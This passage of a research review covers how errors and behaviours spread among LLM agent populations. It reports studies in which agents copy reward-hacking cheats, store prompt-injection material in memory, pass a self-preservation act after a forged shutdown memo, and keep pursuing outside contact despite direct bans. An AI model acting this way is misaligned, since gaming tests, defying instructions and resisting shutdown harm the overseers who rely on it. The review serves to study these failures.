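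This is compatible with the large effect on the threshold of describing peers as "meteorologist" rather than "rumour-spreader". In that experiment, every endorsing peer had the same description, which was about reliability. The medical simulations mixed roles, and a chemist's view on asthma is not obviously better or worse than a mathematician's.

Personas mattered much more when agents had to rewrite a text. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten short news articles through chains of 30 GPT-4o agents. Each agent rewrote the previous version in the voice of one of 21 personas, and an auditing model checked how many of ten factual questions could still be answered correctly from the new version. The text lost fewer than two correct answers on average when every agent played a medical expert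 or an investigative journalist, and 5.5 when every agent played a young parent.

The paper classes an average loss of more than three answers as "propaganda", its worst category. By that standard, 31% of the single-persona chains and 85% of the mixed chains ended in propaganda. The term is much stronger than the measurement justifies, since a rewrite that leaves out a date scores the same as one that invents a date.

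Mixed chains probably did badly because any agent can lose a fact, and later agents, even experts, seldom recover it. Eight of the 21 personas fell into the worst category on average in single-persona chains. No persona could appear more than twice in a mixed chain of 30, so each chain contained at least 15 personas, including at least two of those eight. The agents could not reject the text, so the experiment measures how much agents distort what they pass on, not how willingly they adopt it.

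### Whether stronger models are less susceptible

The smallest models look easier to sway. Llama-3.2-3B gave in to the unanimous wrong peers in 40.8% of cases in the study by Soffer and colleagues, while none of the other 11 models exceeded 16.9%. But this pattern does not hold among larger models. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. On a broad set of exam questions, four wrong peers overturned between 1.8% and 83.7% of a model's correct answers, and the rate was unrelated to model size. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the smaller model yielded less often, with 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents yielding to a majority compared with 39% of Qwen3.6-27B agents.

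Knowledge of the subject better predicted whether a model would resist its peers. Models that scored higher on the exam questions gave up fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.64), and the link between accuracy and resistance was even stronger across the 57 subjects. This link nearly disappeared on short factual questions, which depend on recalling a name or date, and agents facing four wrong peers gave up 71% of their correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the difference to whether a model can check an answer for itself, as it can by reworking a physics problem but can't with someone's date of birth.

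On this account, stronger models will resist false claims in mathematics or programming, but will be little better than weak ones at resisting a false figure from a report they haven't read. Using a stronger model for the third agent in the water-filter example would not have protected it from the error unless the model had checked the report.

The models that held on to correct answers most firmly were also slower to accept a correction when they were wrong. Prompts designed to reduce conformity had the same drawback. The most effective published prompt reduced losses of correct answers to wrong peers by 7.9 percentage points, but it also reduced corrections from right peers by 15.3 points. Only reasoning before answering helped models both keep correct answers and accept corrections, and only on the exam questions. A low adoption rate alone therefore doesn't show that a group is safer,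 because agents that ignore one another can't correct one another's errors either.

More capable models can be more likely to copy cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent until it cheated regularly, then showed its submissions on other problems to models that had not had this training. The table gives, for some of the 14 models, the share of their own submissions that contained a confirmed cheat.

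| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same score, probably for different reasons. Hu and colleagues point out that copying a cheat takes both the skill to reproduce it and the willingness to use it, and a weak model may lack the skill. The rates also depended on the cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied in only 15% to 19% of cases when it saw examples from a second agent that had learned a different cheat.

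Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments (0 of 84). Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since the model reported the faulty test every time. Its true rate of copying could still be about 3.5%, and the experiments covered one kind of task. The result shows that a strong model need not copy, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that frontier models tended to resist designed ideas better, with exceptions. Strong models differ too much from one another for capability to be the main cause. Training in how to treat rules is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it directly.

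A test of whether capability changes how readily models follow their peers would compare several models from one family and measure ability separately from willingness. For cheating, it would first allow each model to cheat, to see whether it can, then forbid the cheat and show the model a teammate's example. For beliefs, it would use questions that every model answers correctly and consistently when alone, and peers would be right as often as they are wrong. Half the questions would have answers a model can work out, and the other half would have answers it can only look up. If stronger models resisted wrong peers on both halves and still accepted correct ones, that would be evidence of better judgement. If they did so only on the first half, more capable models would not solve the problem for agents that depend on one another's reports.

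### Why the network studies disagree about clustering

In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, a belief spread further in clustered networks. In Vaid's, cheating spread slightly further when the links were random, reaching 34% of agents compared with 26% in the other layout. He notes that his design had little power to detect such a difference. The 12 networks were divided among two layouts, two warning conditions and more than one problem, so each figure comes from only a few networks and the gap could be due to chance.

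If the difference is real, the adoption curves can explain it. Clustering helps adoption spread when a single endorsement has almost no effect but several together nearly always persuade an agent. The temperature forecasts roughly met that condition. Cheating did not, at least where the record marked the cheat as accepted, because a single example produced most of the effect. More examples from the same few neighbours then add little, while links to distant parts of the network reach agents that have not yet seen the cheat.

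A very small test in *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows how this works. It simulated 16 people with four contacts each, and two of the 16 started with the new behaviour. In both a random and a clustered network, half of those who heard about the behaviour adopted it. But the news reached all 14 of the others in the random network and only eight in the clustered one, so the random network gained seven adopters and the clustered one gained four. People who declined the behaviour didn't pass the news on, and in the clustered network this kept it from reaching the remaining six. Each network was run only once, so the test illustrates the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The medical simulations by Savcisens and colleagues also showed a slightly larger shift on random networks, but every agent there held an opinion from the start, so reaching new agents played no part.

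Other differences could matter too. The belief study began with several believers among 30 agents, while the cheating study began with one planted cheater among 256. Agents in the belief study also saw only a count of how many had accepted the claim, not one another's words.

An experiment could test whether a claim's adoption curve determines if it spreads further on clustered or random networks. It would use one model, one network size and two claims. Agents would usually adopt the first claim once one neighbour held it, but the second only once three did. Each claim would run on clustered and random networks with the same number of links and initial believers. The believers would start side by side in half the runs and scattered in the rest. Each network counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, so the experiment would need hundreds of networks. If the curve does determine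 this, the first claim should spread further on random networks and the second on clustered ones.

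## Whether larger populations average errors out

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as agents are added, if each agent is usually right and their errors are independent. But agents that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar text, often make the same mistakes. The gain in reliability from using a thousand agents instead of ten therefore depends on how much their errors overlap.

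### The effective number of judgements

Suppose $n$ agents answer the same questions without seeing one another's answers, and each is wrong with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives how much the share of wrong answers varies from question to question. Its variance is

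$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

If the errors are independent, the bracket equals 1. If they are correlated, the variance is the same as in a smaller group of independent agents, and the size of that smaller group is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This is the effective number of independent judgements. For 1,000 agents with $r$ at 0.3, it is

$$\frac{1000}{1+999\times 0.3} = \frac{1000}{300.7} \approx 3.3.$$

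If the errors of any two agents have a correlation $r$ of 0.3, 1,000 agents average out errors only as well as about 3.3 independent agents would. Ten agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. The equivalent number can't exceed $1/r$, which is 3.33 here, however large the group is. With $r$ at 0.01, 1,000 agents are equivalent to 91 independent ones.

The formula assumes that all agents have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation. If the correlations differ, researchers use the average and get an approximation. The formula describes only how much the share of wrong answers varies, not how often a vote is correct.

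Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time and the correlation $r$ is 0.3. In one model that produces this correlation, from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), all the agents give the same answer on 30% of questions and answer independently on the rest. A very large group gets 70% of the first kind right and practically all of the second, for an overall accuracy of about 91%.

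Suppose instead that 70% of the questions are easy and 30% are misleading. Each agent gets an easy question right 86% of the time and a misleading one right 32% of the time. A very large group gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so it scores 70%, the same as one agent. The effective number for 1,000 agents is 3.3 in both cases.

Copies of one model behave more like the second case. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), repeated answers from one model are correlated because some questions are harder than others, and as more answers are added, the vote converges on the model's most common answer. If a model misreads the faint decimal point in the water-filter report more often than not, a majority vote of a thousand copies is more likely to be wrong than a vote of ten.

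Extra agents can still help when there is a way other than voting to identify a right answer, such as a sound proof checker, because one success in a thousand attempts is then enough.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mixing models from different companies solves the problem. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

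On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a vote fails when enough models choose the same wrong option.

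Having the same developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. Accuracy mattered more on the smaller one, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

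Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

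The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

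They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored higher, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. An agent that checks another's work may therefore miss the errors it would have made itself.

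### Correlation among 2026 models

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote raised accuracy only to 93%. On 300 pairs from a second collection, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

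In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' combined vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

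| Models | Task | Average $r$ | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Picking the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three Gemini models | Picking the better answer | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Five small open-weight models | Picking the better answer | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| All eleven of the above | Picking the better answer | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | Hossain and colleagues |
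| Nine models, seven families | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 | Kohli |

Independent judges help only if they are also accurate enough. The eleven-model group has the highest effective number because strong and weak models rarely make the same mistakes (their errors correlate at only 0.07), but its vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. In the second collection, the mixed group was ahead, at 71%.

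Figures like 0.56 may overstate how often strong models share mistakes, because the answer key can contain errors. Suppose judges make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs and the key is wrong on 3%. Every judge that chooses correctly on the pairs where the key is wrong is marked wrong, which raises the measured correlation to about 0.33. If the key is wrong on 5% of pairs and each judge on 3%, the correlation is 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key made little difference, but they tested weaker models, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly matter.

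Kohli's answer key has a related weakness. When all nine models failed, about half of their answers were "contradiction", and the models may use that word more broadly than most people do. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also lists flawed questions and shared misconceptions among the possible reasons GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same confident wrong answers, but that comparison had only 12 questions that both got wrong.

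The correlation also varies widely between tasks and pairs of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which partly reflects surprises that no forecaster could have predicted. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while another group of models averaged 0.90. In the million-step puzzle run by Meyerson and colleagues, errors were rare and nearly independent, and voting worked very well. Estimating the value of a thousand agents therefore requires measuring $r$ on the task at hand.

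All these correlations come from models that answered separately, before any discussion could make their errors more alike.

### How group size changes a preference

Larger groups average out luck even when they don't average out shared tendencies. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using the word-matching game that Passaro and colleagues later ran on networks. In this version, any two agents can meet. Each gains 100 points if their words match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt includes nothing about the rest of the population or about reaching a common choice.

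The simulations used the same four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), one per population. They also used the same kind of probability tables, which have to cover only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues chose 11 pairs of words that models tend to treat unequally, such as "her" and "his".

An agent's individual bias is its preference before it has any memories. The collective bias is the share of simulations in which the population settles on a given word. In populations of 24 agents, Flint and colleagues found three ways the two biases differed.

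- Interaction magnified some biases. Llama and GPT-4o agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" produced populations that chose it more often than the lean alone would suggest.
- Interaction created others. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African".
- In some cases interaction overturned a bias. Agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" formed populations that mostly settled on "gay".

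A preference can appear even when agents start out neutral, because they may not stay neutral once they have memories. After a failed match, for example, an agent might choose one word slightly more often than the other. Testing the agent alone with an empty memory won't reveal this bias, but in a population the small difference affects every later exchange.

The tendency had a stronger effect in larger populations. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", 60% of populations settled on "African" with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can lead a small population to settle on either word, but in a large population these chance effects cancel out and the model's systematic tendency decides the outcome.

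Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation that contains no chance at all. If $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents that leave state $k$, since every interaction changes an agent's memory. The second counts agents that arrive, where $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that an agent in state $i$ ends up in state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. The same starting point always leads to the same result. In some cases only one of the two words gives a stable consensus. In others both do, but populations that start with empty memories always move towards the same word.

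Outcomes became certain at population sizes ranging from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse a bias, as with Llama's preference for "straight", which reversed only in populations of six or more. A few large Llama populations never agreed. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" and populations of the other two models settled on "his".

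### Groups too large to agree

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports a different effect of growth. In its experiment, groups of some models stopped reaching agreement when they were large. Each agent began with one of two meaningless labels, such as "k" or "z". One at a time, agents saw a list of every other agent's current label and had to say which label they supported. They had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

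Let $m$ be the lead of the first label, meaning its share of the group minus the second label's share. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chose the first label was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(b\,m)+1\bigr].$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $b$ the majority force. When $b$ is zero, agents choose at random, and the larger $b$ is, the more strongly they follow the majority. In a group split 60 to 40, the majority's lead, $m$, is 0.2. An agent then joins the majority 69% of the time if $b$ is 2, and 55% of the time if $b$ is 0.5. The expected lead grows to 0.38 in the first case and shrinks to 0.1 in the second, and the dividing line between the two is $b = 1$.

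Complete agreement takes a stronger force. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2b}$. A group of $N$ agents will therefore have about $Ne^{-2b}$ dissenters at any time, and this falls below one only if

$$b > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

That requires a force of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, however, the force weakened as the list of agents grew. The critical size is the group size at which the actual force equals the required force. Beyond it, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially, so in practice the agents never agree.

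The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in 20 attempts with 50 agents. De Marzo and colleagues also started with 150 Llama agents and split the group every time it failed to agree, which left smaller groups that stayed together.

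De Marzo and colleagues found that critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test. This trend comes from a handful of models, all released by mid-2024, and GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. It is also uncertain why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that models perceive the balance of opinion less accurately as the list of opinions gets longer. But when De Marzo and colleagues gave the models simple counting tasks, they found no major difference with list length, which suggests that the models could read the lists but followed the majority less.

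This is consistent with the finding that larger populations become more predictable. Flint's agents met one partner at a time, so each agent's task stayed the same at any population size. De Marzo's agents had to read the whole group's opinions, a list that grew with the group. De Marzo and colleagues also swapped the two labels at random to cancel any preference between them, whereas Flint and colleagues were studying that preference.

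### From conventions to facts

Neither experiment involved a factual error, since a population that settles on "z" instead of "k" has made no mistake. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that groups of individually well-behaved agents could settle into harmful shared states through conformity alone. His experiment shows that models conform when they have no reason to prefer either option, but it does not show that they would conform on something harmful.

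Chance probably also matters less in larger groups when agents are judging facts. If each agent leans slightly towards a false claim after reading its peers, a small group may still escape the error by luck, but a large one will not. If the agents lean towards the truth, a larger group is more reliable. A trial with three agents can therefore be a poor guide to a deployment with a thousand, as the rise from 60% to 100% for GPT-4o shows.

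The critical sizes carry over less well, because an agent with a document to consult has a reason to resist the majority, which none of De Marzo's agents had. Even a preference for one label can matter. When the labels were "yes" and "no" instead of meaningless letters, models favoured "yes" so strongly that they did not always follow a unanimous group. If more capable models do stay in agreement in larger groups, they could also maintain a false consensus there, but establishing that would take an experiment with true and false claims.

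### False posts on simulated social networks

Some of the largest agent populations are simulations of social media. OASIS, which Flint and colleagues mention, can run up to a million agents. Such simulations can track a false post through far more agents than most experiments on agent errors have used, but their agents stand in for human users.

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared false and factual news in a much smaller simulation. It began with 50 agents and added at most two more in each of 40 steps. The agents followed one another, saw a feed of news posts and could like, share or comment on them. About a tenth of the posts were false stories from a database kept by professional fact-checkers, and the rest came from established news outlets. The table gives likes, shares and comments per post, calculated from the published totals for the runs without fact-checking.

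| Model | Factual posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Factual posts drew three to five times as much activity as false ones, and across the three runs the agents shared false posts only four times in total. Liu, Le and colleagues contrast this with human social media, where earlier research found that false news spreads faster and further than true news. Factual posts were also ahead in all 11 runs with some form of fact-checking.

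The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The factual posts were mostly popular, non-political stories, and the false ones were widely circulated hoaxes, so the two groups differed in subject as well as truth. Activity was also erratic. In one run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, activity on factual posts rose twelvefold even though the fact-checker identified no false stories. Successful fact-checking can't have caused that rise, so similar rises in other runs are hard to attribute to it.

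The agents also shared posts about half as often as the people they imitated. Liu, Le and colleagues surveyed 204 people, built an agent to imitate each one, and showed both groups the same 30 posts. The agents liked and commented about as much as the people did, within the margin of error, but averaged 0.84 shares per post compared with 1.64 for the people. Since sharing is how a post reaches new readers, a simulation with these agents would probably underestimate the spread of any story, true or false.

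Even a perfect imitation of people wouldn't show how agents' own errors spread. An agent told to play a credulous person plays the part well when it shares a hoax. In MOSAIC, the researchers supplied every false post and counted a comment as activity even if it called the story false. An agent writing a research report has no such role, and its mistakes come from its model, its sources and the other agents' notes. Vaid's 256-agent networks come closer to that situation because the agents were doing their own work, but he didn't vary the size of the networks to see whether larger ones cheated more.

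## Whether errors fade or persist in long runs

In the contagion model, an agent has a fixed chance per round of dropping an error, called the recovery rate δ. If δ stayed at 0.1 and the agent never met the error again, it would have about a 0.5% chance of still holding the error after 50 rounds. Neither condition is reliable in long runs. An agent's earlier mistakes stay in its context and can make new ones more likely, its memory can return a claim long after the source is gone, and two agents can keep answering each other because neither has a rule for stopping.

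### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's own mistakes affect its later work. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it is simple enough to rule out most other explanations for the results. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

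Single-turn scoring checks each update against the total the model last wrote, so it counts each error only once. If the true total is 40 but the model has written 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as a correct update. Accuracy per turn would therefore stay constant if a model made new errors at a constant rate, but it fell as the runs went on.

That fall could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history had no errors, any drop since turn 1 had to come from length. They could then isolate the effect of errors by comparing histories of equal length with different error rates. They found that both length and errors reduced accuracy, and they call the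 effect of errors self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of mistakes, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted mistakes rose. The likely reason is that developers train language models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a list with many mistakes will most probably continue with another. Models use the same ability to learn from good examples in a prompt.

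The experiment changes the history directly, so it is better evidence of cause than figures from ordinary runs. For example, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that wrong steps cluster, but this could partly reflect hard stretches of a task, where an agent would fail repeatedly whatever its history contained.

Self-conditioning need not make errors grow without limit. As an illustration with invented numbers, let $x$ be the share of earlier turns that were wrong, and let the chance of an error in the next turn be $a + bx$. Here $a$ is the error rate with a clean history and $b$ is the strength of self-conditioning. If $b$ is below 1, the share of errors settles at

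$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With $a$ at 2%, the final share of errors is 4% when $b$ is 0.5 and 20% when $b$ is 0.9. $b$ also determines how long a bad start matters, because the gap between the current share of errors and its final level shrinks in proportion to $t^{-(1-b)}$, where $t$ is the number of turns. Between turn 10 and turn 1,000, the gap shrinks by 90% if $b$ is 0.5, but by only 37% if $b$ is 0.9. The effect of a bad start fades in both cases, but when $b$ is 0.9, hardly any run would last long enough for anyone to notice.

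Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable for the thinking versions of Qwen3, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't achieve this. Telling them to check their answers helped somewhat but didn't achieve it either. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why the thinking models did better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thought about each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too.

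I don't expect this immunity to carry over fully to research or office work. In this task, the dictionary and all the words are still in the prompt at turn 100, so a model can presumably add everything up again instead of relying on its old total.

An agent on the tenth day of a project often can't check an old result against its source, because it may no longer have the document or any other record of what it said. Reasoning probably protects an agent better against repeating a careless pattern than against relying on a wrong figure.

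Sinha and colleagues report the effect not only in sums but also in agents doing simulated household chores, shopping online and answering research questions with tools.

Handing the work to a new agent removes the old mistakes from the context. In Vaid's experiments, most of the carry-over of cheating disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. But any false statement in those notes still passes to the new agent.

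### Records that outlast their source

How fast a stored falsehood fades depends partly on the retrieval rule. At the decay rate in *Generative Agents*, a record that no agent retrieves keeps 79% of its recency score after 46 hours and 15% after 16 days. It can still outrank newer records if it seems important and relevant.

A 2026 experiment lasted about that long and included a case of reuse after 46 hours. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the start-up Emergence released the results of its Emergence World 2 simulation on 15 September. According to Inc. Russia, it had eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Grok 4.3. The eighth used a mix of models. The agents earned a digital currency,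 voted, built tools and remembered past events. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the Grok town died out on the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy.

Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents malicious messages in three waves. The first wave contained a link from an unknown sender, the second a similar link that seemed to come from another resident, and the third put the harmful instructions in the message itself. Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned others. But some kept interacting with the material, and agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information in several cases. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again.

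Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. Despite the agents' warnings, the harmful record had entered memory under a harmless description. An agent that later retrieves the record without the warning has no obvious reason to avoid the link. However, this case involved only one agent and one link, and it concerned a dangerous link rather than a false claim about the world.

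The second test is closer to an ordinary falsehood. On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo in the name of the town's administrator, claiming that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Techno-Science reports that some agents in every affected town acted on the memo or published it before checking it, and could then pass it on as true.

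The towns then responded differently. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini agents passed an act to preserve their legacy, and over the following five days approved several more constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the memo and published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to refute the memo publicly, and by then, according to Inc. Russia, a context had built up around the invented threat.

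A constitutional amendment needed the support of at least 70% of the living agents. If all ten Gemini agents were still alive, at least seven had to vote for each change. These votes are firmer evidence of collective action than a count of messages repeating the memo, but they don't prove that the memo caused every amendment, since the agents may have had other reasons to abolish a central bank. Refuting the memo would not by itself repeal any amendment, just as correcting the 81% figure in the water-filter example would not restart the cancelled trials. Some consequences are even harder to reverse, as in a scenario Barkley describes in which agents accepted false information from one another without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent.

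The memo also had an advantage over most hallucinations because it seemed to come from the one party with real power over the town. Xie and colleagues found that official-looking falsehoods spread far more reliably than plain false statements from a peer. Emergence designed the simulation to expose weaknesses and ran each town once, so the results show that these failures can happen, but not how often. They also don't show that DeepSeek v4 Pro generally corrects falsehoods faster than Claude Opus 4.8.

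Shared plans could be equally persistent. The agents in the Claude town decided, without being told to, that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four real people answered them. The goal persisted through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in the agents' instructions. Because it was a goal and not a factual belief, no document could have refuted it. Its persistence suggests that changing agents' instructions may not remove something they have already built into their work.

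### Exchanges without an exit

An error can also stay alive because the agents never stop talking about it. If each message has a chance $c$ of drawing a reply, the average length of an exchange is

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

messages. That is 20 messages when $c$ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. When $c$ is 1, the exchange has no end.

Some instructions set $c$ at 1 without anyone intending it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days. According to the study's project page (Bau Lab, 2026), the agents were Ash and Flux, both running Kimi K2.5 on the same owner's server. Someone other than their owner had set up the exchange as a relay experiment. Both agents had persistent memory and could act without human approval for each step, so nothing in the system's normal operation forced a pause.

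The agents could fall into this loop without believing anything false. A loop harms accuracy when the exchange contains an error, because each reply puts the error back into the other agent's context. Under a retrieval rule like the one in *Generative Agents*, the loop would also keep refreshing the stored record of the error. An exit condition stops this but leaves the record in place.

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) described loops and errors combining at a much larger scale, in groups of ten to more than 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. Agents often got stuck repeating the same actions or accumulated errors through hallucinations, and an agent that miscommunicated its intentions could mislead others into further hallucinations and loops. One common cause was that separate parts of an agent handled speech and action, so an agent could promise one thing while doing another. Altera's remedy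 was to pass information through a single decision module that guided both. The project is now mainly of historical interest, since it used models from 2024. The paper discusses compounding errors to explain the agents' design and does not measure how long a given error lasted.

Agents in the 2026 towns developed habits of speech through repetition. One agent began using the phrase "ledger remembers who" to warn that no action would go unpunished. Others took it up, and over 16 days the agents used it almost 5,000 times, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. In a town of ten agents, that is about 31 uses per agent per day.

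Such phrases can make errors harder for people to find. The share of messages the researchers could not understand reached nearly 55% in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town, but mostly stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. Useful habits also lasted. Agents in the mixed town adopted the term "cold read" for an independent check to settle a dispute, and used the term 1,472 times. La Nación doesn't report how often those checks found the right answer.

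A group can also stop when it should continue. After the researchers finally cut off outside contact, the Claude agents decided that working further on their goal was pointless and took a collective vow of silence. Their messages fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working. An exit condition therefore has to distinguish a finished task from one the agents have jointly abandoned.

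### When a long run goes off course

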